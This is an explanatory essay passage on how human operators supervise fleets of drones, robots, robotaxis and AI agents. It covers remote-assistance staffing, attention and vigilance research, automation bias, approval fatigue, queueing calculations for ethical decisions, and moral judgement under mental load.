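The trial and the fan-out formula are compatible if the formula is applied to groups. Suppose a commander takes one minute to set up a tactic, and ten drones then carry it out for nine minutes without help. Fan-out is 9 ÷ 1 + 1 = 10 groups, so the commander can direct a hundred drones. Group command lengthens neglect time because the software handles problems that would otherwise need a person, such as choosing a drone or finding a way round a building. It also spreads each minute of the commander's attention over ten drones.

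If the commander has to check each drone for 15 seconds before launch, a group of ten takes another two and a half minutes, which raises interaction time to three and a half minutes and lowers fan-out to between three and four groups. With a minute of checking per drone, fan-out falls below two groups, or fewer than twenty drones. These figures are invented and leave out waiting time, but they show how quickly the advantage of grouping disappears when drones need individual attention.

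The trial also used a different standard of success. In Cummings and Mitchell's formula, the time a drone spends waiting for help counts against the operator. An OFFSET commander could leave drones blocked, or lose many to simulated attacks, and still complete the mission. The vehicles were cheap, and the team expected losses. That standard would not suit our eight delivery drones if one were descending towards a street party.

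### Remote assistants for robotaxis

Robotaxi companies employ remote assistants, who help driverless cars from an office when the software needs guidance. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants were on duty at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per person. The ratio may have changed since then, because DiMauro's *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (2026) put the fleet at 4,000 in October and reported plans for 20,000 by the end of 2027. The ratio is also only a rough guide to workload, because some cars are off the road at any moment and some of the 70 assistants belong to a specialist team that deals with collisions and the police.

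Remote assistants mostly answer requests rather than watch the cars. In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey questioned seven companies about remote assistance, and the replies from Aurora (2026), Waymo and others describe what their staff may decide. Aurora's staff can advise a driverless truck but cannot drive it, and the truck is designed to pull over safely if nobody responds. Motional's staff can approve a plan proposed by the car or suggest another route. As a last resort, Tesla's staff may drive a car themselves at up to 10 miles per hour.

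At Waymo, a request goes to any free assistant with the right training. The exchange typically lasts seconds, and the assistant then waits for a request from another car. According to Waymo's letter, the car usually resolves its question before an answer arrives. Answering requests takes much less attention than watching every car continuously, but it relies on the car to detect when it needs help.

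The total time requests take matters more than the number of cars, but outsiders cannot calculate it. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, found that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. Suppose each request takes 20 seconds and all 43 cars are on the road. If each car asked for help about once every 20 minutes, an assistant would be busy 70% of the time. If a citywide problem made every car ask once every five minutes, the assistant would have nearly three times as much work as time to do it, and the queue would grow until requests slowed down.

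Something similar happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut put traffic lights out of action. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes they ask a person to confirm it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a surge of requests created a backlog and the delays added to the congestion. According to the county's transportation authority (SFCTA), at least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency services, holding up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires.

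Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Missy Cummings, who helped develop the fan-out formula with wait times, argued that the episode showed a need to regulate remote assistance. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing them might require moving particular cars first, which is hard for assistants who handle each car separately.

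According to its letter, Zoox monitors in real time how busy its remote staff are. If they are too busy, the company brings in more staff, transfers work to another centre or reduces the number of available robotaxis.

Remote assistants sometimes face serious decisions. After a Waymo car struck a pupil in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, a remote assistant called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

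A wrong answer to a simple factual question can also have serious consequences. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car correctly stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", which set the car moving again, and it drove past the bus while children were boarding. Nobody was hit. The NTSB was still investigating when it released this preliminary account in March 2026, and there is no evidence so far that the assistant was overloaded.

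## Why do operators miss more as the agents multiply?

Extra agents usually bring extra problems, but operators can miss more even when the number of problems stays the same. In *Show Me What's Wrong* (Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues, 2024), people watched either three or six simulated robots follow set routes across a map. Every five seconds, a randomly chosen robot began to drift off its route. Six seconds later it either corrected itself or stopped completely. The operator could send it back by selecting it in a list and clicking on its route. Because the interval was always five seconds, people watching six robots had more places to look but no more problems to solve.

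The 21 people in the analysis, mostly students, each did four runs of two and a half minutes, with three or six robots and with or without a warning icon in the list. Without warnings, they took an average of 1.2 seconds longer to redirect a drifting robot when there were six robots than when there were three. With warnings, the difference was only 0.2 seconds and was not statistically significant, so most of the extra delay came from finding the problem. When there were six robots, two stopped completely in a typical run without warnings, compared with none in a typical run with warnings.

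In real fleets, each agent also brings problems of its own. Dahiya, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *On the Impact of Interruptions During Multi-Robot Supervision Tasks*, showed 39 people video from either four or nine robots moving around a building. Each robot spent about 30% of the time stuck, circling or turning from side to side. If nobody stepped in, an average of 1.2 of the four robots, or 2.7 of the nine, would be in trouble at any moment. Most people who watched four robots reported more than 70% of the faults, while those who watched nine reported a clearly smaller share.

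### What an alert can hide

Warnings made people faster in Bahodi and colleagues' experiment, but they also seem to have changed where people looked. In interviews, more than half of the participants said that when warnings were on, they used the map mainly to send robots back, not to watch them. No eye-tracking data support this. The habit did no harm in the experiment because every drifting robot set off a warning. The drone descending towards the street party would set off none, so an operator who watched only the list would miss it. The experiment included no problems without warnings, so it doesn't show how many of them people would miss.

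*Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) came closer to measuring this. Sixteen young adults ran simulated reconnaissance missions with one drone and one ground vehicle. They identified targets for the drone, helped the ground vehicle past obstacles and answered radio messages. They also had to press the space bar if they saw an icon move on the map. They noticed 35% of the moves that happened while they were working on the drone's targets, but only 13% of those that happened while the ground vehicle's status bar was flashing for help.

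Psychologists call this *change blindness*. People often fail to see a change that coincides with another visual event, such as a flash. Higher workload also made people miss more. When the drone had twice as many targets, they noticed 28% of the moves without a flash, down from 42%.

Parasuraman and colleagues did not vary the number of vehicles, but a larger fleet sends more requests for help, so more changes elsewhere will coincide with a request. It seems fairly safe to infer that operators will miss more of these changes, though the exact percentage missed depends on the display and on how important people thought the moving icons were. Such lapses also appeared to cause most of the waiting in Cummings and Mitchell's simulation.

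A study of professionals suggests that training does not remove the problem. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Hügli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) tested 115 airport security screeners who had help from an explosives detector. The screeners missed more knives when the detector drew their attention to the wrong part of the bag, though each screener had only one machine.

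### The cost of switching

Even when an operator knows which agent needs help, turning to it takes time. The team that won DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, a contest for robots that explore underground, had one person supervise its robots. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) describes switching between robots as the supervisor's main limitation. After selecting a robot, he often had to request its map or sensor data, wait for it, and then decide where to send the robot. He also had to check another display for the state of the mission and reports of objects the robots had found, and the combination overloaded him. The team thought a single display would have helped, so part of the difficulty came from the software.

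Part of the reason is mental. Squire and Parasuraman (2010) had people supervise four or eight robots in a simulated game of capture the flag. People were slower when they switched to a different kind of action than when they repeated one. This delay was no greater with eight robots than with four. If this holds elsewhere, larger fleets slow operators down mainly by making them switch more often. Switching also took longer when the robots were more automated, possibly because people had followed the robots' actions less closely.

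*The Impacts of Multi-Agent Quantity, Type and Transparency on Mental Workload* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) compared working with one agent at a time with monitoring two at once. One kind of agent recommended which unmanned vehicle to send on a mission, and the other kept a ship on its route. Twelve students did the same total number of tasks in each condition. With two agents at once, their average NASA-TLX workload score rose from 40 to 48, and their average self-rated situation awareness fell from 25 to 17. The awareness rating was 15 when the two agents were of different kinds and 18 when they were of the same kind. These are self-ratings from very few people, but they suggest that a mixed fleet is harder to follow than a uniform one. A mixed fleet can still keep its operator less busy if some of the vehicles rarely need attention, as in Nehme's experiment.

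In a separate experiment with 22 students, Xu and colleagues varied the agents' *transparency*, meaning how much of its reasoning each agent displayed. For example, the vehicle assistant could show its recommendation alone or with the calculation behind it. The more transparent versions reduced the average workload score from 42 to 36 and raised accuracy from about 75% to 82%. Xu and colleagues did not vary transparency and the number of agents together, so it's unclear whether explanations still help an operator who has to read eight of them.

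Interruptions also make operators switch attention. Dahiya and colleagues sometimes interrupted people by asking about a faulty robot or giving them a message to retype. Both raised workload, the message more so, but neither significantly changed the share of faults people reported. These results may understate the harm. If a fault began during an interruption, the study measured response time only from when the person returned to monitoring. People could also spot faults from how a robot was moving, so they had little to remember. An interruption would probably do more harm to an operator who has to recall why a drone changed route an hour ago.

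Research on automated cars gives a larger figure. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) reports that drivers often need about 27 seconds to recover from another task before taking control. If a drone operator needed the same time before each 30-second interaction in the earlier fan-out example, the limit would fall from ten drones to between five and six, even without queues. But taking over a moving car is a different job from answering a drone's request, so 27 seconds is only a rough indication of how long a switch might take.

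### Watching for rare problems

Attention also fades when little happens. Mackworth (1948) had people watch a pointer move round a dial in regular steps and report the occasional double step. They missed about one in six double steps during the first half-hour and about one in four during the second. Psychologists call this decline the *vigilance decrement*.

These figures may not apply directly to a fleet, because eight drones are more interesting to watch than a dial, and adding drones makes it less likely that half an hour will pass without an event. But a busy operator may still be looking for something rare. In an experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), people searched a long series of pictures for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Some of these errors were hasty key presses. Fleck and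 Mitroff (2007) found that people missed far fewer rare targets when they could correct their last answer.

This result carries over to a fleet better than Mackworth's does, because its participants were busy searching the whole time. Suppose one landing request in five hundred would land a drone among people. Doubling the fleet doubles the dangerous requests, but they are still one in five hundred, and the operator has half as long to look at each request.

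### Complacency and the irony of automation

*Complacency* is insufficient monitoring of a machine that seems to be working well. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied it with a flight simulation in which people steered and managed fuel by hand while software monitored the engine gauges, and they had to step in when the software missed a fault. They caught only about a third of the software's failures when its reliability stayed constant, but about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. When watching the gauges was their only task, they caught nearly all the failures, whether or not the reliability changed.

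Complacency thus depended on having other work to do. People with several tasks had reason to look less often at a machine that seemed dependable. They had only one automated system to watch, but an operator with eight drones faces much the same conflict between tasks. I think this is one of the safer inferences from single-machine research, although the percentages would differ.

Bahodi and colleagues found signs of a similar effect with several robots. People rated the robots as more capable when there were six than when there were three, even though all of them followed the same rules. One likely reason is that the total number of problems was fixed, so each robot went wrong less often in the larger group. Another is that people were slower to reach a drifting robot, which gave it more time to correct itself without their help. One participant said that seeing this "made me trust them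 more".

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then has to handle the hardest cases with less practice, because the machine does the routine work that used to keep their skills sharp. Bainbridge also pointed out that designers often install a computer because it makes decisions better than a person, and then ask a person to check those decisions.

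A drone operator who landed every flight by hand would learn how a drone behaves in a gust beside a tall building, but one who handles only the landings that the software can't manage may never learn this. Greater automation also lets a company give each operator more drones, so the operator has followed less of any one flight when they have to step in.

Bainbridge's argument mainly concerns tasks and skills. In 2017, Mica Endsley, who developed the three levels of situation awareness, described a related problem with attention, which she called the *automation conundrum*. As Saghafian and colleagues explain, more reliable automation makes people less vigilant and less aware of what the system is doing, so they are less able to intervene when it fails.

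Better automation can still make a system safer overall, even if the operator misses a larger share of the failures. Suppose a fleet makes 10,000 landings, of which 100 would go wrong without the operator, who catches 80 and misses 20. With better software, only ten would go wrong, but the operator has become less attentive and catches two. The operator now misses 80% of the failures instead of 20%, but the number of bad landings falls from 20 to eight.

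The benefit can disappear if the company also expands the fleet. Three times as many drones would have 30 failures in 30,000 landings. Even if the operator still caught a fifth of them, they would miss 24 bad landings, more than before the software improved, although the risk per landing would still be lower. These numbers are invented, and no experiment has measured how far an operator's catch rate falls as both reliability and fleet size increase.

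### Accepting advice in a hurry

Agents also recommend actions, and an operator may accept a bad recommendation because of automation bias. A larger fleet can leave less time to check each one. If each drone sends one recommendation a minute, an operator with two drones has 30 seconds to check each recommendation, while an operator with five has 12.

In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?*, Tatasciore and Loft (2024) tested roughly this change in time. Participants chose unmanned vehicles for missions by accepting or rejecting a computer's advice, with either 25 or 12 seconds to decide. With 12 seconds, they were less accurate in deciding when to follow the advice and reported a higher workload. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) report in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* that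 these participants also caught fewer of the computer's errors when they had less time. Showing more of the computer's reasoning improved accuracy but did not cancel the effect of the shorter time.

The task involved several vehicles, but Tatasciore and Loft varied the time limit, not the number of vehicles. The result therefore applies to a larger fleet only if the extra agents shorten the time available for each decision, which they often will unless the agents can safely wait.

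Time pressure does not always make people follow a machine more blindly. Rieger and Manzey (2022) gave people either 9 or 4.5 seconds to look for threats in X-ray images of luggage. Some worked alone, and others had a decision aid of high or low reliability. In one experiment, the aid gave its advice before people inspected the image, and the shorter time reduced performance with or without the aid. In another, the advice came after people had looked for themselves, and the shorter time reduced performance only for those without an aid. The results suggest that looking first may offer some protection against time pressure, though they would be more conclusive if one experiment had tested both orders.

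Even so, people working with the aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone. Salatino and colleagues note that participants agreed with many of its incorrect recommendations. A person added to a reliable system can therefore miss its mistakes and also make its decisions less accurate.

In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021), participants had to uncover X-ray images piece by piece, which recorded how much of each image they inspected. Under greater time pressure, they uncovered less of the images that contained no threat. A decision aid that was right 85% of the time made them worse overall at finding threats. A fleet operator in a hurry may likewise check the battery and the address but never open the camera picture. However, luggage screeners deal with one image at a time, so these results don't measure the added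 difficulty of keeping track of other agents.

People may overuse advice from a highly reliable aid and ignore good advice from an unreliable one (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2024, *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*). An operator monitoring several types of agent would have to learn a different level of trust for each.

People can check more carefully when they know a decision matters. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, participants again chose unmanned vehicles, but some decisions had more money at stake. When more was at stake, participants were more likely to reject wrong advice and to check it with a calculator, even though this cost them money. They also reported a higher workload. An overloaded operator may have little effort to spare for such checks, and may not realize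 the stakes are high if a message looks routine.

In this experiment, greater transparency made people check the advice less often but did not make their decisions more accurate. Tatasciore and Loft found that transparency improved accuracy, as did Xu and colleagues. An explanation may therefore help people judge advice in some tasks and replace checking in others.

### Getting used to alerts and approval requests

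*Habituation*, the weakening of a response to something that happens repeatedly without consequence, can begin quickly. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) scanned people's brains while they looked at computer security warnings. Activity in visual areas fell sharply the second time a warning appeared, and fell further with more repetitions. Warnings that changed their appearance held attention better.

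Behaviour at work changes too, which matters because a weaker response in the brain doesn't prove that someone will make a worse decision. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analysed how 112 primary care clinicians responded to reminders in a medical records system. Clinicians became less likely to accept reminders as they received more of them, especially when many were repeats for the same patient. The researchers found no sign that newly introduced alerts lost their effect simply over time. The clinicians may have been learning, correctly, that most repeated reminders contained nothing new.

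The same probably happens to people who supervise agents. Eight drones with the same software send the same request in the same words, so their operator sees it eight times as often as someone with one drone. If almost every request is harmless, approving them becomes a habit. This is one cause of approval fatigue. Even an operator who isn't overloaded may not read the four-hundredth identical request. We can't tell from the warning studies how many requests it takes to form the habit, or whether people recover after a break.

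### When there is too little to do

Giving an operator fewer tasks would reduce many of these problems, but only up to a point. Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013), in *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, had people supervise simulated vehicles for four hours. The system needed their input only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. The participants were distracted almost half the time, and they became less able to keep their attention on the task during the session. Unlike the dial experiment, this study provides direct evidence about people supervising several agents.

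Distraction didn't always ruin performance. Four of the five best performers were distracted more than a third of the time. One of them did almost as well as the top performer by looking back at the screen at regular intervals. Regular checks worked when the system needed help only occasionally, but a person who checks every few minutes could miss a drone that descends into a crowd in fifteen seconds.

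Sharing a fleet between two people can also leave one of them with too little to do. *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2019) compares two ways for a pair of operators to control a group of robots. In one arrangement, the work demanded little attention from one operator, who felt more out of the loop. Giving operators a wider choice of how to control the robots made that person more engaged. The difference in how long they were active was not statistically significant, so the evidence is mainly the operators' ratings of their own experience.

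An extra demand can help or harm an operator's performance, depending on how busy the operator is. *Adaptive Automation As A Task Switching And Task Congruence Challenge* (2011) examines automation that turns on and off during a task, which makes people switch between jobs. The switching harmed performance when people were busy but improved it when they had little to do. A request to inspect a drone's route might help an operator stay alert when little is happening, but distract them when two other drones have just sent requests for help.

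## Why do ethical decisions fit badly into a monitoring job?

Ethical decisions are more likely than other requests to suffer when an operator is busy. They can take much longer than technical decisions, and often nothing on the screen marks them as ethical. Some wrongs become visible only when someone compares what several agents have done. The operator may never learn whether a decision was right, and by the time they reach a case, the harm may be permanent. These five points rest mostly on argument and calculation, because researchers have rarely studied ethical decisions in people who supervise fleets of agents.

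### One long decision delays all the others

When an operator has to choose between two empty landing spots for a drone, they can compare them on the map and answer. If the choice is between a road with traffic and a schoolyard that is probably empty, the operator has to find out who might be hurt and decide which risk is worse. *Allocation of Moral Decision-Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2020) points out that a person who was doing something else also needs an update on the task and an explanation of what is morally at stake. The paper argues this from examples and does not measure how long it takes. The time needed probably varies a great deal, since some ethical decisions, such as stopping a drone above a crowd, are quick.

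This variation causes delays of its own. The table of waiting times given earlier came from a special case of a formula that works for any mix of long and short requests:

wait = λE[S²] ÷ (2(1 − ρ))

- λ (lambda) is the average number of requests that arrive per second.
- S is the time the operator spends on a request, and E[S²] is the average of the squares of these times.
- ρ (rho) is utilisation, which equals λ multiplied by the average of S.

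In *M/G/1 queue*, Virtamo derives the formula in two steps. The first is the wait for the operator to finish the current request, which averages λE[S²] ÷ 2 seconds, counting it as zero when the operator is free. The second is dividing by 1 − ρ, which adds the wait for any requests ahead in the queue. The times are squared because other requests are more likely to arrive during a long request, and they then wait longer for it to end.

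Suppose five agents together send one request a minute, and each request takes 30 seconds. Then λ is 1/60, E[S²] is 900 and utilisation is 50%, so the mean wait is 15 seconds. (The earlier table gave 30 seconds at this utilisation because it assumed that requests varied randomly in length.)

If one request in 20 raises an ethical question that needs 300 seconds of thought, the average request takes 43.5 seconds and utilisation rises to 72.5%, just above the 70% rule of thumb. E[S²] rises almost sixfold, to 5,355, and the mean wait rises to about 162 seconds. If every request took 43.5 seconds, the mean wait would be only about 57 seconds at the same utilisation. Most of the delay therefore comes from the variation in how long requests take.

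The operator could cut the mean wait to about 18 seconds by spending one minute on each ethical question instead of five. An employer who judges operators by waiting times would see a large improvement, even if the decisions had become careless.

These figures are only an illustration, because the formula assumes that requests arrive at random and that waiting does not affect how often they arrive. A closed group of five agents would queue less, since by these figures an average of 3.4 of them would already be waiting for help or getting it. The formula is more accurate for a large fleet in which each agent rarely asks for help.

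### Noticing that there is a decision to make

A drone's sensors can detect a low battery but not unfairness, so Van der Waa and colleagues treat noticing moral problems as a separate job, which they call *moral supervision*. The operator has to recognise a situation, identify what is morally at stake and judge whether it is important enough to need a moral decision.

One example is a person who supervises surveillance drones. The drones do most of the work themselves, but occasionally one is about to profile someone, which means classifying the person by appearance and movement. The operator has to spot these cases and decide whether the invasion of privacy is justified. If overload or underload makes the operator miss one, the drone goes ahead and has in effect made the decision itself.

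Van der Waa and colleagues did not test this, but an experiment on hurry suggests how people can miss an ethical decision. Darley and Batson (1973), in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, sent seminary students, one at a time, to a nearby building to record a short talk. Some were to talk about careers for seminary students, and others about the parable of the Good Samaritan, who helps an injured stranger after two religious officials have walked past. The researchers told some students that they were late, some that they should go straight over, and the rest that they had a few minutes to spare.

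On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, who coughed twice and groaned. Of the students with time to spare, 63% offered some form of help, compared with 45% of those told to go straight over and 10% of those who were late.

The analysis included only 40 students, and the percentages imply groups of 8, 22 and 10. The middle group was larger because of a mistake in the random assignment. Only one of the ten late students helped, so a second helper would have doubled the rate. There appears to be no direct replication. The experiment is reasonable evidence that hurry can reduce helping, but it gives a poor estimate of the size of the effect.

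In interviews afterwards, almost all the students mentioned the man as possibly needing help. But some indicated that they had not seen the scene as calling for an ethical decision while they were hurrying past. Others seemed anxious when they arrived, and Darley and Batson concluded that they had decided not to stop because the experimenter was depending on them. A drone operator might likewise fail to recognise an ethical question, or recognise it and move on because seven other drones need attention.

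The main results do not show how often each of these happened, because Darley and Batson used a single scale for noticing and helping, as the online critique *Good Samaritans in experiments* points out. The critique also disputes their conclusion that thinking about the parable did not increase helping. Ten of the 19 students who had prepared a talk on the parable helped, compared with six of the other 21. The difference was not statistically significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a real effect. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that reminding busy operators about ethics is useless.

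Later research on time pressure is mixed. *Nonzero-Sum Time Perception Is Associated with Greater Willingness to Help* (Niiya, Yakin and colleagues, 2025) describes the time available as one of the strongest predictors of whether people help. But *The effect of time pressure and ego depletion on young children's helping* cites some studies in which time pressure made adults more cooperative and others in which it made them more selfish.

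The finding that people cooperate more when they have to decide quickly is uncertain. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Project Examines Cooperation Under Time Pressure*, an attempt to repeat it in several laboratories was only partly successful. About 65% of the participants did not keep to the time limits, and the results depended on whether the analysis included them. These experiments also ask people to choose whether to cooperate, so they do not test whether someone in a hurry would notice the choice. How mental load affects people who already know they face a dilemma is a separate question.

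### Wrongs that no single agent commits

Even an operator who checks every request for ethical problems can miss a wrong that appears only when several agents' actions are put together.

Suppose a storm leaves 32 homes in a city without heating, eight in each of four districts. Four AI agents each manage one repair van, which can visit six homes a day. Each agent sends its van to the nearest home that still has no heating, which keeps driving time short. Three districts are in the centre, close to the depot, and the fourth, Hillside, is across the river. By evening the vans have restored heating to all 24 homes in the central districts, but all eight homes in Hillside are still cold. If more heating systems fail in the centre overnight, Hillside will be last again the next day.

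Each visit and each van's route was reasonable. With only one van, 26 homes would still be cold, some in every district, and few people would blame the agent for staying near the depot. The unfairness appears only when the four vans together have served everyone except Hillside. As with the rejected job applicants, an operator who approves the visits one at a time has no reason to refuse any of them.

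Reading one van's log would not help much either. If the vans had chosen homes at random, a given log would still have had about a 15% chance of showing no visits to Hillside, but the chance of all four logs showing none would have been about one in ten million. Someone has to read the logs together to see that the pattern is not an accident.

That may be impossible if the vans belong to different companies. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, warn that interactions between agents can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can address. Their framework, prepared for the Australian government, also includes the risk that oversight "saturates faster than humans can intervene". It describes how such failures could arise but does not estimate how often operators miss them.

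The right decision in one case can also depend on cases that have not arrived yet. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people without medical training to act as hospital doctors in a simulated pandemic. In each round they had to place 16 patients but had only three intensive care beds and six ordinary hospital beds, so the rest had to be treated at home.

Participants found that following the ethical guidelines strictly for each patient would cause a shortage of beds later. Many therefore planned ahead. For example, they might send a severely ill but otherwise fit patient to an ordinary ward to keep an intensive care bed for someone in worse condition. By relaxing the guidelines for some patients, they followed them better for the group as a whole. Someone who saw only one of these decisions might have taken it for a mistake. This planning depends on situation awareness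 of the whole system, which is hard to maintain under overload.

### Little feedback to learn from

An operator who sends a parcel to the wrong roof will probably hear about it from the customer, but an unfair decision may bring no complaint. A rejected job applicant may never find out that software removed everyone with a gap in employment, and the residents of Hillside may blame the storm. If nobody complains about either fair or unfair decisions, the operator can't tell them apart and may conclude that approving everything works well, which could make approval fatigue worse.

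Knowing the outcome does not always tell you whether a decision was right. In the pandemic experiment, refusing intensive care to a severely ill patient could break the guidelines, but so could giving it to a moderately ill one, because a sicker patient might need the bed later. Van den Bosch and colleagues therefore asked an expert in medical triage to judge which decisions were acceptable for each patient.

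Only 54% of the decisions followed the guidelines by the expert's standard, partly because there were too few beds. This share varied significantly with how the participants and an AI agent divided the work, but the participants' satisfaction with the decisions did not. This suggests that they could not easily tell when the decisions were better. However, each participant rated only four decisions per round, so the study could have missed a difference in satisfaction.

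Operators usually get feedback on technical decisions sooner than on ethical ones, but there are exceptions. Some technical faults stay hidden for months, and a patient who has been treated unfairly may complain immediately. Operators can also learn from their ethical decisions if someone reviews them and explains the mistakes, but this takes extra work and may happen long after the operator has forgotten the case.

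### Harm that happens during the wait

The fan-out formula counts every second of waiting equally, whatever happens during it. A company can refund a customer for a late parcel, but a patient who loses too much blood may never recover. Van der Waa and colleagues give the example of a surgical robot, where someone has to decide quickly how to stop a bleed, but disinfecting a wound may be able to wait. They warn that when a machine hands over a moral decision, briefing the person may take so long that the decision comes too late.

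Waiting can also remove the best options. A drone with a failing battery might be able to reach an empty car park when it first alerts the operator. If it hovers for three minutes while the operator deals with other requests, the car park may be out of range. The operator then has to choose between a road and a schoolyard, a dilemma that did not exist when the alert arrived.

The order in which the operator takes requests can therefore matter as much as the average wait. Dealing with quick requests first is a natural way to shorten a queue, but it makes the long ones wait. In the earlier example with five-minute ethical questions, the standard extension of the formula to queues with priorities gives these mean waits:

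| Order | Routine requests | Ethical requests |
|---|---|---|
| As they arrive | 162 seconds | 162 seconds |
| Routine first | 85 seconds | 309 seconds |
| Ethical first | 216 seconds | 60 seconds |

These figures assume the operator finishes each request before starting another. They also assume the operator can tell which requests are ethical before opening them, which is often impossible. Putting ethical requests first is not always right either, because a routine request about a failing engine may be more urgent than a difficult ethical question that can wait until tomorrow.

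### Could rules settle most of these cases in advance?

Many ethical cases are routine, and people can settle them with rules set before the agents start work, such as the limit on landing near groups of people. These rules take none of the operator's time during the shift and apply the same way no matter how many cases have come before.

The queue calculation partly supports this objection. If rules settled half of the ethical requests in the example, the mean wait would fall from 162 seconds to about 65. Settling half of the routine requests instead would reduce it only to about 80 seconds, even though it would remove 19 times as many requests.

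Rules work well when people can describe the case in advance, broadly agree on the answer and rely on the agent to detect when the rule applies. The landing limit can meet these conditions, but an instruction to treat every district fairly is too vague to determine what the vans should do. The city could reserve some of each day's visits for each district, which would prevent the problem in Hillside. But this rule would have to cover all four vans together, and someone would have to foresee or notice the problem first. Sending each van to the nearest cold home also seemed like a sensible rule in advance.

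Rules can also conflict. Van den Bosch and colleagues give the example of guidelines that favour younger patients over older ones and fitter patients over less fit ones. These give no clear answer when the choice is between a fit older patient and an unfit younger one.

In one version of the 2021 experiment, an agent placed all the patients by itself, using the guidelines and the values the participant had stated beforehand. Its decisions followed the guidelines less often than when the participant decided with the agent's advice or divided the patients with it, but did not differ significantly from the decisions of participants working alone. The agent used a fixed scoring method and could not change its goals as the situation developed, so a current AI model might do better.

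Rules for routine ethical cases would leave the operator to decide the unusual ones with less practice, as Bainbridge warned about automation in general. The agent would also have to recognise cases that did not fit the rules and pass them to the operator, and it could miss the ethical question just as a person might.

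## Does mental load change moral judgement?

A busy operator who recognises an ethical decision might still make it differently from one with time to think. An influential theory predicts that people under mental load become less willing to harm one person in order to save several. Psychologists have tested this prediction since the 2000s, and their experiments, taken together, do not show that load reliably has this effect.

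### The dual-process theory

Most of the experiments use *sacrificial dilemmas*, in which someone can save several people by harming fewer. In the best-known example, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers, and pulling a lever would divert it onto a track where it would kill one. In another version, the only way to save the five is to push a large stranger off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Most people approve of pulling the lever but not of pushing the stranger, although each action would save five people and kill one.

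Psychologists call approval of the sacrifice a *utilitarian* judgement, after the view that the right action is the one with the best overall consequences. They call disapproval *deontological*, after the view that some actions are wrong even when they do more good than harm. These labels describe answers, and the people who give those answers may never have heard of either view.

The psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues explain the two kinds of answer with the *dual-process theory of moral judgement*. An automatic, emotional process makes people recoil from harming someone, while a slower, more effortful process weighs the consequences. Patil et al. (2021) stress that in this theory the two processes work independently, though they favour opposite answers in a sacrificial dilemma.

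The slow process depends on working memory. If another task is using that memory, utilitarian judgements should take longer and become rarer, while deontological judgements should be as quick as before. Suppose a drone with a failing motor is coming down towards five people, and its operator can steer it towards one person instead. According to the theory, an operator who is also watching seven other drones would be less likely to steer it away from the five.

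The theory predicts a stronger effect when the harm is direct and personal, as when pushing someone off the footbridge. Drone operators act through a screen, which is more like pulling the lever, so the effect on their decisions may be small even if the theory is right.

### The digit-search experiment

In *Cognitive Load Selectively Interferes with Utilitarian Moral Judgment*, Greene, Morelli and colleagues (2008) tested the prediction on 82 people. They used difficult personal dilemmas, such as one in which enemy soldiers will find a group of hidden townspeople unless a parent smothers a crying baby. Each dilemma appeared one character at a time, with digits scrolling beneath it. In the load condition, people also had to press a key whenever they saw a 5.

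Searching for the digit slowed utilitarian judgements by about 0.75 seconds on average and had no measurable effect on the speed of deontological ones. It did not make utilitarian judgements less common. The paper's title is easy to misread because the "interference" it mentions was only this delay.

Greene and colleagues suggested that people were determined to push through the distraction. Scientific American's *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* objects that this makes sense only if people already knew they wanted to reach a utilitarian judgement. It also suggests that the delay might have occurred because utilitarian judgements often depend on the number of lives at stake, and a stream of digits confused people and made them recheck the numbers. A search for letters or colours would not have this problem.

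Even if the delay is real, it hardly matters to someone supervising drones, because it would add only one second to an ethical decision that takes five minutes.

Response times are also poor evidence for the theory. In 2001, Greene and colleagues found that people were slow to approve of personal harm. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (Quinlan and Cohen, 2025) describes a reanalysis that traced this result to a few dilemmas in which fewer than 5% of people approved. The pattern disappeared when those dilemmas were removed. In a reply, Greene argued that the critics had confused the dual-process theory with the distinction between personal and impersonal dilemmas.

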